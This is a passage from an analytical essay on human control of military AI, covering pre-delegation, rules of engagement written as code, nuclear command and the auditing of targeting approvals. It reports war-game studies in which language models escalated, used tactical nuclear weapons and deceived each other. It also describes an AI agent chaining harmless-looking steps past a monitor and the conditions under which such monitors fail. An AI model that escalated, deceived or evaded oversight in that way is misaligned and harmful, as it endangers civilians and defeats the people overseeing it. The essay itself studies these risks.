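Published opinion therefore leans towards having machines advise and people decide. This doesn't rule out pre-delegation, because a commander who sets the conditions on Monday for an attack on Thursday can also say that he made the final decision. The leadership distrusts its officers, so it might even prefer pre-delegating to software over pre-delegating to colonels. A program approved in Beijing would apply Beijing's conditions without a colonel's ambitions affecting the decision. This is an inference from how the Party commands the army, and no published PLA text cited here proposes it.

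### Advance permission as human control

Supporters of meaningful human control can accept some advance permission, since Article 36 already lets one decision cover several objects. Advance permission is compatible with control if the person who gives it can foresee fairly well what the machine will do.

A captain who switches on her ship's automatic guns for ten minutes meets that test if she knows that the only fast objects approaching are missiles. She fails it if she leaves them on for a week near a busy airport, because she can't know what will fly past days later. Permission to attack "anything behaving aggressively" would fail even for ten minutes. A sensor can measure an object's speed and heading, but nobody can reliably predict which vehicles a model will classify as aggressive.

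When authority to fire is delegated in advance, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition means that the machine should hold fire whenever the person who authorised it would have wanted it to. The Patriot failed this test when it shot down the Tornado, because the crew wanted to destroy missiles but the software's criteria also fitted a friendly aircraft returning home.

A permission to use force can meet the standard of war control but not that of meaningful human control, or the reverse. If the leadership in Beijing approves detailed conditions for a strike, it keeps the decision at the centre, as war control requires. But the strike is not under meaningful human control if nobody who approved the conditions understands the village beside the target. A captain on the spot may have meaningful human control because she understands the village well and sets narrow limits on her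 drones, yet her attack can still violate war control if her government is trying to end the war.

### Holding back on the machine's own judgment

A military AI seems to need less permission to stop than to fire, because wrongly sparing a lorry usually does less harm than wrongly destroying one. The American rule on breaking off an attack and the ICRC's proposal on self-neutralisation both partly reflect this.

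But the directive requires restraint only when a weapon can't keep to its limits. It neither requires nor forbids designers to make a drone call off an attack when it detects an ambulance. Such a feature would be useful, especially when the drone is out of contact with people who would have cancelled the strike themselves. The drone would be responding to something the operator couldn't have known when she approved the target.

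The argument for stopping is weaker in defence. If a gun on a crowded ship holds fire because an incoming missile looks a little like an airliner, the delay could kill more people than a mistaken shot would. Designers therefore can't assume that inaction is safer. They need to know how likely each mistake is and how many people it would hurt, and a commander at sea in wartime will estimate both very differently from one on patrol beside a civilian air route.

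For the PLA, stopping can also be a political act. Its textbook already tells leaders to guard against goodwill gestures being misread. If hundreds of drones turned back because their software had detected civilians, the opponent might take it as a ceasefire offer or a sign of weakness, though the leadership had not chosen to send either signal. War control thus gives Chinese planners a reason to restrict a machine's freedom to hold back, as well as its freedom to attack.

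### Language models in war games

Researchers have no public record of a language model choosing whether to escalate a real war, so they study simulated ones. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, describes the best-known early experiment. In each game, one model controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. On each turn, it chose each country's actions from a list of 27, from sending a message to launching a full nuclear attack. Some games began peacefully, and others with an invasion or a cyberattack.

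All five models in the experiment escalated at least some of the time, often suddenly, and they tended to build up arms even in games that began peacefully. A few models used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 that had not been through the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Its written explanation for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." A military would be unlikely to deploy that version. The experiment also had no human players, so it couldn't show whether the models were more aggressive than people.

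In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared the responses of 214 national security experts with those of language models in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. People and models broadly agreed, but they differed over particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Describing the human players to the models as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices. A military staff that used such a model to predict a particular opponent's actions would therefore learn little about that opponent.

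Two studies from 2025 found that a model's tendency to escalate depends heavily on which model it is and how people use it. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at CSIS tested seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios and collected more than 66,000 answers. Qwen2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small Llama model recommended escalation more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models also tended to recommend less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter ran a war game based on Rivera's design. They substantially reduced escalation throughout the game with two simple interventions that needed no technical expertise, and argued that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature.

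This result helps careful users, but it also means a careless one could push a model the other way. An officer who tells a planning model to seize the initiative has changed its instructions too, perhaps without considering how that will affect its advice on escalation.

In February 2026, Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, published *AI Arms and Influence*. He had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, sent a public signal and chose an action, which didn't have to match the signal. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total, and wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

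At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare, and some of it came from accidents that the simulation added at random. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none surrendered or made a real concession, even when losing. They also deceived each other, and their threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance.

The result most relevant to pre-delegation is that GPT-5.2 escalated sharply in games with a known final turn, although it was restrained and tended to lose in open-ended ones. A model that seemed cautious in ordinary tests might therefore recommend an early attack once its user told it that an opportunity was about to close. PLA writers value the initiative most in that situation.

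The 95 per cent figure is very weak evidence of how often a fielded system would recommend nuclear use. It comes from only 21 games, and companies have since replaced all three models with newer ones. The rules rewarded winning, and the players had no population to lose or voters to answer to. Models may also respond differently to a game than to a real crisis. Human players do too, but Reid Pauly's 2018 study of American war games from the Cold War found that senior officials and officers were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons even when nothing real was at stake. Payne's models showed no such restraint with tactical nuclear weapons.

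War games are better at showing how a system can fail than how often it will. If a test finds that a model escalates sharply before a deadline, buyers can check for that behavior in the product they mean to use, with its own instructions and safeguards. The results also apply more to planning software and advice to leaders than to weapons. The Patriot ran on fixed criteria and did not reason about strategy, so evidence about language models would not have predicted its mistakes. But results vary with the model, instructions and deadline, which is already a strong reason not to give a language model advance permission to widen a war.

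### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru. According to the American account, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed that military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had made such a statement together.

The statement required little change from either government. American law and practice already gave the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, and the PLA already reserved it for the central leadership. On this point, war control and the Western standards require nearly the same thing. The statement is still useful because either government can cite it if the other seems to be moving towards automatic launch.

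The Lima statement doesn't specify which human must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower secretly gave some American commanders advance permission to use them if an attack cut them off from the president. A general who acted on such permission would satisfy the statement's wording, but his decision would alarm anyone who thought it meant control by the two leaders.

The larger omission is the information that reaches the decision-maker. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false and told his superiors so. He had no authority to launch anything. If software had replaced him and passed on the alarm as genuine, the Soviet leaders would still have controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they would have had only minutes to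 make it and would have relied on a false alarm.

The Biden administration's policy was broader than the Lima statement. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on starting and ending nuclear use. The word "informing", which is missing from the Lima statement, covers Petrov's job. The omission matters for China as well as for the United States. The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* says China could, if necessary, launch a retaliatory strike after confirming that enemy missiles were on their way but before they landed. Such a strike would be consistent with China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first only if the warning was right.

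The statement also leaves out conventional attacks on nuclear forces. An autonomous weapon might sink a submarine without knowing that it carried nuclear missiles, and the country that lost it could take this as the start of an attempt to disarm it. The attack would raise the risk of nuclear war even though no machine had decided to use a nuclear weapon. The two leaders did not agree on any way to check each other's systems.

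Most later steps have been domestic or multilateral. In December 2024 Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The Senate committee's 2026 draft would go further by banning the use of AI to decide on a launch. In November 2025 a UN General Assembly committee adopted a resolution on the dangers of putting AI into nuclear command systems. The United States and Russia were among the few countries that voted against it.

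Washington and Beijing do not appear to have published any agreement since Lima that defines human control or extends it to early warning. American officials announced no text after Trump and Xi discussed autonomous weapons in November 2026. An agreement on early warning would be sensible. Each government could promise that a trained person with access to at least two independent kinds of sensor will assess any warning of a nuclear attack before it reaches the leader. Neither would have to reveal its software, and each would benefit if the other kept the promise.

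## Writing each doctrine as rules a machine can follow

A naval officer can act on the order "keep the strait open, but don't provoke anyone" because she has a fair idea of what her commander would consider provocation. Software designers have to turn every part of that order into a test the software can run. They have to specify who may give it orders, which targets it may attack, where and for how long, how certain it must be, what it does when it is unsure or loses contact, and who can stop it.

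Rules of engagement already answer many of these questions for people. The Geneva research institute GCSP (2024) proposed using them to regulate military AI because they are concrete but flexible. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on commanding soldiers and machines together, lists explicit and validated rules of engagement among the requirements for human control.

Some weapons have followed coded rules for decades. The Phalanx, an automatic gun that protects ships, even assesses the result of its own fire, as Sari (2026) notes. But it only has to determine, roughly, whether something fast is flying at the ship, while most attacks require harder judgments.

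### Conditions on a single attack

The Western standards can be written as a test that a weapon runs before each attack. It may engage only if all five of these conditions hold:

- **Authority (*A* = 1):** someone entitled to order the attack has done so, the order is still in force, and nobody entitled to stop the attack has stopped it.
- **Class (*c* ∈ *C*):** the target's class, *c*, is on the list of permitted classes, *C*.
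- **Confidence (*p* ≥ *p*₀):** the probability that the target really belongs to that class is at least *p*₀.
- **Harm (*h* ≤ *h*₀):** the expected harm to civilians is no more than *h*₀.
- **Bounds ((*x*, *t*) ∈ *B*):** the place, *x*, and the time, *t*, are within the limits the commander set.

If the software can't establish one of these, it treats the condition as unmet and holds fire.

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, introduced on 8 June, comes close to this form. The bill would require weapons that use AI to finish engagements within a designated time and area, and only against designated targets. A weapon that couldn't do so would have to stop until an operator and a commander had evaluated the problem. The bill contains no figures for confidence or harm.

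The American standard and meaningful human control can use the same test with different values. Under the American directive, commanders and reviewers choose most of those values. The ICRC would fix more of them in a treaty, by limiting *C* to objects that are military by nature, excluding places with civilians from *B* and capping the number of engagements. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), an article on its law and policy blog, repeats the case for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. In code, that ban would remove people from *C*, but it would not protect people inside a vehicle that is still a permitted target.

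Meaningful human control also requires the operator to understand the specific target and its surroundings. No sensor on a weapon can measure this understanding. Software can check that the operator looked at the screen for a minute, but she may have been thinking about something else.

Whether the confidence condition is met depends partly on how common attackers are. Suppose that recognition software correctly flags 95 per cent of attack boats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other boats. If half the fast boats in an area are attackers, a flagged boat has a 95 per cent chance of being one. If only one in a hundred is an attacker, the chance falls to 16 per cent, because harmless boats are so numerous that they make up most of those flagged. With *p*₀ at 90 per cent, the weapon may fire in the first case and must hold fire in the second, even though the camera image is identical. Somebody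 therefore has to give the software an estimate of how common attackers are, and a commander who expects an attack will choose a high number.

The harm condition is a poor translation of proportionality because a cap ignores military advantage. With a cap of two civilians, a weapon could kill two to destroy an empty lorry but couldn't risk three to stop an artillery battery from shelling a city. American doctrine has such a number, the non-combatant casualty value, which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses to test language models. Commanders have used such numbers mainly to determine who must approve a strike. This is a good use for a cap in software too, as long as the ordinary legal judgment still applies below the cap and someone more senior decides above it.

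### A ceiling on the whole conflict

War control needs the same conditions, since China also says its military AI must comply with humanitarian law, and one more that applies to the war as a whole. Let *L* be the level the conflict reaches and *L*₀ the highest level the leadership will accept. An act is permitted only if

*P*(*L* > *L*₀ | act) ≤ *ε*

The chance that the act pushes the conflict past the ceiling must be no greater than *ε*, a small risk that the leadership also chooses. This formula is a translation of the doctrine, not one the PLA has published. It has to use a probability because nobody can be sure how an opponent will respond.

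That response depends on how the opponent interprets the act. Suppose a Chinese vessel sinks an enemy boat. If the enemy sees this as local self-defence, the chance that it escalates past the ceiling is 2 per cent. If it sees the sinking as the opening of a larger attack, the chance is 60 per cent. If the second interpretation has a 10 per cent chance, the total risk is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 60, or about 8 per cent. If it has a 30 per cent chance, the total risk is about 19 per cent. With *ε* at 10 per cent, the shot is allowed in the first case and forbidden in the second. These figures are invented, and the difficulty is that no one has a reliable way to replace them with real ones.

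The vessel's sensors can't determine the enemy's interpretation, which may depend on a speech in Beijing the day before, missiles that moved that morning, or a faction in his own cabinet. There have been too few wars between major powers to estimate the probabilities from history. The enemy also has reasons to conceal or understate what he would tolerate. If he discovers the ceiling, he can provoke Chinese forces in ways they can't answer without exceeding it. Language models could produce an estimate, but in war games their choices have varied with the model, the instructions and the deadline.

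Checking acts one at a time also misses how risks accumulate. If each of 50 attacks has an independent 2 per cent chance of crossing the ceiling, a 10 per cent limit on the risk of each attack would allow all of them, but the chance that at least one crosses the ceiling is 64 per cent. The software would need a running total of the risk for the whole war, including from the acts of units it can't contact.

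Holding fire can also be risky if it encourages the enemy to escalate. When the risks of firing and holding fire both exceed *ε*, the rule doesn't determine which to choose. Leaders might then prefer the less dangerous option, but they would have to specify that in advance.

In practice, leaders would probably replace the estimate with limits a machine can check, such as a ban on attacks beyond a certain line, on certain kinds of ship or after a certain hour. They would then apply war control to the weapon by setting narrower values for *C* and *B*, and its code might look much like that of an American weapon under tight rules of engagement. These limits couldn't capture the doctrine's main strength, which is that somebody keeps judging whether the war as a whole has grown beyond its purpose, so people at headquarters would still have to make that judgment.

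### An invented example

The figures in this example are illustrative. During a small naval war that both governments are trying to contain, an uncrewed patrol vessel detects unidentified boats 12 km away, closing at 40 knots (20.6 metres a second). They will arrive in about 583 seconds. An operator ashore needs 90 seconds to decide whether to fire, and a distant headquarters needs 20 minutes. The permitted class is enemy attack craft, and the confidence threshold is 90 per cent. The vessel has to fire before the boats come within 2 km, or its gun can't stop them all.

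| Seconds after detection | Distance | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 km | Radar detects the boats; confidence that they are attack craft is 60 per cent; headquarters receives the first report |
| 340 | 5 km | The camera gets a clear view and confidence rises to 92 per cent; the operator begins to decide |
| 430 | 3.2 km | The operator has decided |
| 486 | 2 km | Last moment to fire |
| 583 | 0 km | The boats arrive |
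| 1,200 | | Headquarters replies |

The operator has 56 seconds to spare. Headquarters replies more than ten minutes after the boats arrive.

| | Link working | Link lost before the camera gets a clear view |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate human judgment | The operator may approve the attack; a supervised automatic gun may also fire unless she stops it | Fire only if officials have approved the vessel as an autonomous weapon and it stays within its commander's limits; otherwise hold fire |
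| Meaningful human control | The operator may approve the attack if she understands what the boats are and what is near them | Hold fire, because fishing boats also use the strait |
| War control, decision kept at headquarters | Hold fire, because the answer comes too late | Hold fire |
| War control, with pre-delegation | The operator or the vessel may fire if the boats meet conditions set in advance | The vessel may fire if they meet those conditions, and nobody can call it off |

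When the link is working, the two Western standards differ over the automatic gun. The American exemption for supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vessels covers the gun, so the operator doesn't have to approve each shot. The ICRC's limits would rule it out in a strait with civilian traffic, though the operator could still order the attack herself.

If the link fails after she has selected the boats, the American directive lets the vessel finish the attack.

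Schiff's bill would revive the 2012 directive's lost-link rule, which allows attacks only on targets an operator has already selected, and extend it to autonomous weapons. The wording covers individual targets, specific groups and "general classes or specific types of targets". A programmer would have to decide what this means for an operator who selected the class "enemy attack craft" before the patrol, even if lawyers left the question open. On one reading, she has selected every boat in the class, including these boats. On the other, each boat is an individual target that she has never seen, so the vessel must hold fire. The second reading fits the purpose better.

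The table assumes that the Chinese leadership has reserved the decision to fire for headquarters. If it has, headquarters has no time to decide after the boats appear, so headquarters can either accept the possible loss of the vessel or give permission in advance. Giving permission to the operator keeps a person in the decision but doesn't work once the link fails. Giving it to the vessel works without a link, but the vessel could then break a ceasefire that began after it sailed, and it would fail China's own test for an acceptable weapon.

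The vessel could avoid this choice in two ways, but each has a drawback. For headquarters to reply before the boats come within 2 km, the vessel would have to detect them nearly 27 km away. Because of the curve of the Earth, a radar 10 metres above the water can't normally detect a boat 2 metres high beyond about 19 km, so another ship or a drone would have to spot them. The vessel could also flee. At 25 knots, it would cut the closing speed to 15 knots, and the reply would arrive about a minute and a half before the boats came within 2 km. But by then the vessel would be 15 km from its post, and an enemy who learned the rule could use a few speedboats to clear the strait.

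Holding fire may well be the right choice here because nobody is on board, and losing a machine is often better than widening a war or sinking the wrong boats. The choice would be much harder if the vessel had a crew of thirty.

This problem also arises in the US, where Schiff's bill would require a "designated commander" to review any use of force against targets not previously authorised. The bill defines that commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon. Read literally, this could be an admiral in another time zone who also needs 20 minutes. Commanders would then authorise broad sets of targets in advance to avoid the delay, so a bill meant to protect human authority would encourage pre-delegation.

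### Turning written rules into code

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) credits the roboticist Ron Arkin and his colleagues with the first system that let a machine check its own use of force, an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. The governor was a separate module that first checked whether an attack broke any prohibition. If not, it searched for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to destroy the target with the least collateral damage.

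*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that the robot has to classify people correctly before any of these rules can apply. A soldier who has surrendered is protected, but a civilian who takes part in the fighting is not. If the robot confuses the two, the governor will follow its rules correctly but apply them to the wrong person.

Coded rules also need exceptions. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) encodes laws for robots in defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule can permit, require or forbid an act and a stronger rule can defeat it. For the patrol vessel, one could write:

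- *r*₁: unidentified boat ⇒ firing forbidden
- *r*₂: boat has opened fire ⇒ firing permitted
- *r*₂ > *r*₁

The last line makes self-defence override the general ban. The logic can apply this ranking consistently but can't justify it. A government that cared more about containing the war than about protecting its patrol vessels might let the ban override self-defence.

*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) lists ten rules of engagement for an AI-run checkpoint, each with a priority. The machine may not use lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, and if intent is ambiguous it falls back on "defensive monitoring". Both are sensible defaults, but sensors detect speed, heading and perhaps a raised rifle, not intent itself, so somebody must decide which of these counts as confirmation.

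Another rule requires trying to de-escalate before using any force. It has the same "critical" priority as the rule on lethal force, and neither includes an exception for a gunman who is already shooting. Operators can't override any of the rules, so whoever writes them effectively has more authority over the use of force than the soldier at the checkpoint.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose putting the rules into the mission plan in *Law at the Speed of AI*. A planner writes an ordinary operation order and attaches a coded clause to each relevant paragraph. Each clause gives a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and who must be notified. Before the machine acts, a separate component allows the act, refuses it or refers it to a named officer. The clauses can run on a chip inside the machine, so they still work without a communications link. The machine's authority lapses at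 limits fixed before launch.

The plan can also require several officers to approve some kinds of attack, which would suit the PLA's paired commanders and commissars but would take time. If two officers on shore each needed 90 seconds and decided one after the other, the patrol vessel would get its answer at second 520, when the boats were already too close. Blycha and colleagues' worked example is an invented search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and they leave lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper. Their design for enforcing limits on where a machine goes is plausible, but they have yet to apply it in detail to a decision to kill.

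*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) deals with violations that can't be detected from any single act. In one scenario, an AI agent that arranges medical evacuations requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft. It then plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo manifest, whose free text now mentions ammunition, and sends the aircraft across. Each step can pass when checked on its own, but together they misuse the medical emblem.

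The monitor remembers earlier steps and checks place, sequence and text together. It tries each proposed action on a copy of the simulated world before allowing it. In tests on two military tasks and one civilian task, the full combination of checks stopped every attack without a false alarm, while any one or two of them let a substantial share through. Four in five of the missions it interrupted still reached a lawful result. The protection can fail if the monitor can't see all the agent's tools or if someone forges the evidence. The agents in these tests were also doing staff work, not firing weapons.

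This is the most promising work for war control, because escalation also builds up through steps that each look acceptable. But while the law on medical emblems is written down, nobody has a written list of the sequences that would make an opponent widen a war, and the opponent may not know them either.

A language model could instead read the rules and apply them directly, without translating them into logic. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from wars since 1945. The best closed models mostly complied with the law of war, but small models suited to battlefield hardware broke it in up to nearly 70 per cent of cases. Compressing the models and removing information made their decisions worse, while having them reason explicitly helped. Newer models have appeared since March 2026, so the scores are probably out of date. The gap between large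 and small models is still a concern for the patrol vessel, because once its link fails it has to rely on whatever model fits on board, and nobody can check the answer.

It therefore makes sense to put fixed limits outside the model. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (Mako, 2026) describes monitors for American combat drones that keep the autonomy software within tested limits. If the software strays, the monitors can switch to a simpler mode or return control to a person. In April 2026 a Northrop Grumman test aircraft switched between three companies' autonomy software during a single flight. If the software can change in mid-air, the limits should be in a separate layer that doesn't change with it. Such a layer can reliably enforce a boundary or a time limit, but it can't determine whether an attack is proportionate.

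### What precise rules miss

The Washington Examiner's September 2026 commentary *Trump's AI mandate* argued that the Pentagon should hardcode human control instead of refining its definition of killer robots. But a programmer can't hardcode human control until somebody defines it, and "appropriate" and "meaningful" are hard to turn into numbers. In the Lieber Institute's *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict*, the law professor Ashley Deeks notes widespread scepticism about translating abstract, context-dependent legal ideas into code. She thinks militaries would still benefit from algorithms informed by the law, for example to help predict whether an attack would be proportionate. That seems right, provided a person treats the prediction as advice.

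The American advocacy group ARI tries to put a number on human involvement in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills. Commanders could waive the minimum if they notified Congress, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to gain even a minimal grasp of a situation, and that extra time helps less after about seven. One study it cites as evidence measured how long drivers in a laboratory needed to understand a traffic scene.

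The patrol vessel's operator needs 90 seconds, so a five-second window would let the navy comply with the law while giving her no real chance to decide. ARI accepts that time alone doesn't guarantee meaningful oversight and calls five seconds a minimum, but designers may allow operators only that long. A minimum time based on how long trained operators take with the particular weapon would be harder to write into a statute but much more useful.

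*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) goes further and scores meaningful human control as a weighted sum. Understanding the system and predicting its behaviour count for 25 per cent each, the ability to override it for 30, and time to intervene and later auditing for 10 each. The weights are illustrative, and the paper found no published basis for them. A sum also allows high scores in some areas to offset a critical failure in another. A weapon that left its operator no time to intervene could still score 90 per cent, even though the operator could not use the override. Each part would need its own minimum, as in the five conditions for an attack.

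*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) rejects this approach. It argues that fielding autonomous systems and then limiting them to satisfy a demand for control is paradoxical, and proposes replacing "control" with "command". But armies limit what every weapon and soldier may do, so limiting autonomous systems is less paradoxical than it sounds. A commander who directs a machine in advance also has to decide when her instructions should expire.

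Opponents will look for ways around any precise rule. If the vessel fires only on boats faster than 35 knots, attackers will approach at 34. If it never fires near fishing boats, attackers will travel among them. Commanders can keep the thresholds secret or vary them, but then outsiders can't judge whether the rules are adequate.

Schiff's bill would generally exempt supervised defensive weapons from senior review, but not if a weapon protecting a base or a crewed ship covers a densely populated area. The exception doesn't mention weapons that protect uncrewed vessels, so in a crowded harbour, a gun on an uncrewed boat wouldn't need the review required for the same gun on a crewed ship. This looks like an oversight, and software that followed the text exactly would reproduce it.

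Testing won't necessarily find such mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that checking a product against its specification cannot detect a case the specification left out. Suppose the boats in the strait really are enemy attack craft, but their crews are racing across to surrender. With the link down, the vessel could classify the boats correctly, find no civilians nearby, stay within its limits and kill the crews, unless somebody had written a rule about white flags.

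## Checking whether the rules were kept

A rule about white flags protects nobody if the weapon's makers forget to program it, the crew switches it off, or the government conceals that it failed. Catching these failures takes three audits. Engineers and lawyers can examine a weapon before anyone uses it. After an attack, investigators can review the records of what the people and the machine did. Legislators, judges, reporters and other governments can then test the government's account. A military may do well in one audit and badly in another, because a missile that flies exactly where its crew aimed it will pass its technical tests even if the crew aimed it at a school.

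### Before anyone uses the weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a party that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The party doesn't have to publish the result of this legal review or explain its method. China is a party to the protocol and the United States is not, but the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own rules and has published far more than China about how it does so.

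Lawyers who review an autonomous weapon depend on testers, since nobody can tell from a manual whether a drone will confuse a minibus with a troop carrier. Even if a drone makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that it errs less than about once in 100 attacks. To show that it errs less than once in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 trials without a mistake, and the result would hold only for conditions like those on the test range.

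In the United States, an operational testing office that Congress created in 1983 oversees the armed services' tests and reports to both Congress and the secretary of defence. In May 2025 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46. He argued in a memo that its work was redundant and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The services have their own testers, but those testers work for the organisations that want the weapon.

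Hegseth had also dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025. The dismissals may make other lawyers hesitate to reject a weapon the secretary wants, though they don't prove that later legal reviews were lax.

Much of what outsiders know about Chinese testing comes from the complaints of Chinese specialists. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a CSET study, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of these, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Several specialists thought that standards for intelligent weapons were at an early stage and that the PLA lacked adequate standards for testing them. Some said that tests were expensive and dangerous, and that an autonomous weapon could not be tried in every situation. They proposed standard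 datasets for AI-enabled missiles and dedicated test sites for unmanned equipment.

The articles are good evidence that Chinese engineers worry about testing, but weaker evidence of how the PLA tests, because many of the authors had no access to secret programmes. Bresnick also treated recommendations as signs of present weakness, because specialists who openly criticise the PLA can damage their careers. That is sensible, but it risks counting ordinary suggestions as evidence of failings. Even the newest articles are almost four years old.

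In the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026), Gerald Mako judged weapons by whether engineers build duties under the law of war into them from the start, as features an auditor can check, such as an abort function or a record of how the system weighed harm to civilians. He found that China affirms its treaty duties in its National Defense Law but publishes no detailed review procedure. He also found little public evidence of such features in China's export drones or targeting software.

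One of his examples is a system that a Chinese state company demonstrated in March 2026, in which a single operator directed up to 96 drones. If the operator spent 20 seconds checking one target for each drone, the checks would take 32 minutes.

Mako concludes that China often puts speed and military priorities ahead of the law. He may be right, but if China carried out its reviews in secret, there would be as little public evidence as if it neglected them. American companies also advertise their safeguards, which makes the United States look better in his comparison, though he accepts that Western systems aren't uniformly transparent or compliant. His evidence does show that outsiders, including the dozens of states that have bought Chinese armed drones, can't confirm that China's reviews work.

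### What a recorded approval proves

A log can record who approved a target and how long she had the file open. A few seconds would suggest that she hardly looked, but a longer time doesn't prove that she understood the target, so an auditor needs other evidence that she used judgment.

An officer's override rate doesn't measure how well she catches the software's mistakes. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. An officer who rejects exactly those 50 has the same 5 per cent override rate as one who rejects 50 at random and catches two or three of the mistakes.

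Planting mistakes would give a better measure. Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert a picture of a weapon into the image of an ordinary bag, so that supervisors can see whether the screener notices. A military headquarters could similarly add false targets to the ones officers review in exercises, such as a clinic that an old record identifies as a barracks. It could then measure what share of false targets each officer catches and what share of valid ones she wrongly rejects. The exercise would need realistic workloads and deadlines, because officers may miss mistakes under time pressure that they would otherwise catch.

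The best-known reports of people approving targets without judging them come from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and Local Call. The officers described Lavender, a system that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and served only as a "stamp of approval". The check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man. According to the officers, the military knew from a sample that the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

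The military has not published logs that would show whether the rules were kept. Even the total numbers of approvals and rejections would help. For example, if one name in ten was wrong and the officers approved 99 of every 100, they approved at least nine-tenths of the wrong names.

Experiments suggest that even conscientious people can trust a machine too much. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the Pentagon's 2023 directive, and Lauren Kahn studied 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then could change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little tended to trust it too much. This excess trust levelled off only among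 people with the most knowledge and experience.

This should worry any army that plans to give its officers a short course on AI, because knowing a little about AI may be worse than knowing nothing. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no lives at stake, so the size of the effect could be quite different among trained officers.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran a harsher test in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Their 558 participants saw a quick series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its mark and had to decide whether it showed an enemy or civilians, and whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50, no better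 than chance. Most real software is right far more often than this robot, so people would be even more likely to accept its occasional mistakes.

Training and organisation also matter, and an auditor who examines only the software will miss them. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), another CSET study, Kahn and two colleagues compared the Army's Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's air-defence system, and found that the two services took different approaches to automation and crew training.

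### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), which retells a Bloomberg investigation. Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

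The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike on the school. American forces were attacking an Iranian base next door, and the school building had once been part of that base. Officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

By 2017 the school apparently had its own entrances and was walled off from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system that wasn't linked to the main target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, adds that reviewers looked at the building several times but no one updated the database.

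The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, the imagery was probably newer than the walls and the playground, so its age can't be the whole explanation. Someone may have misread it or never compared it with the label.

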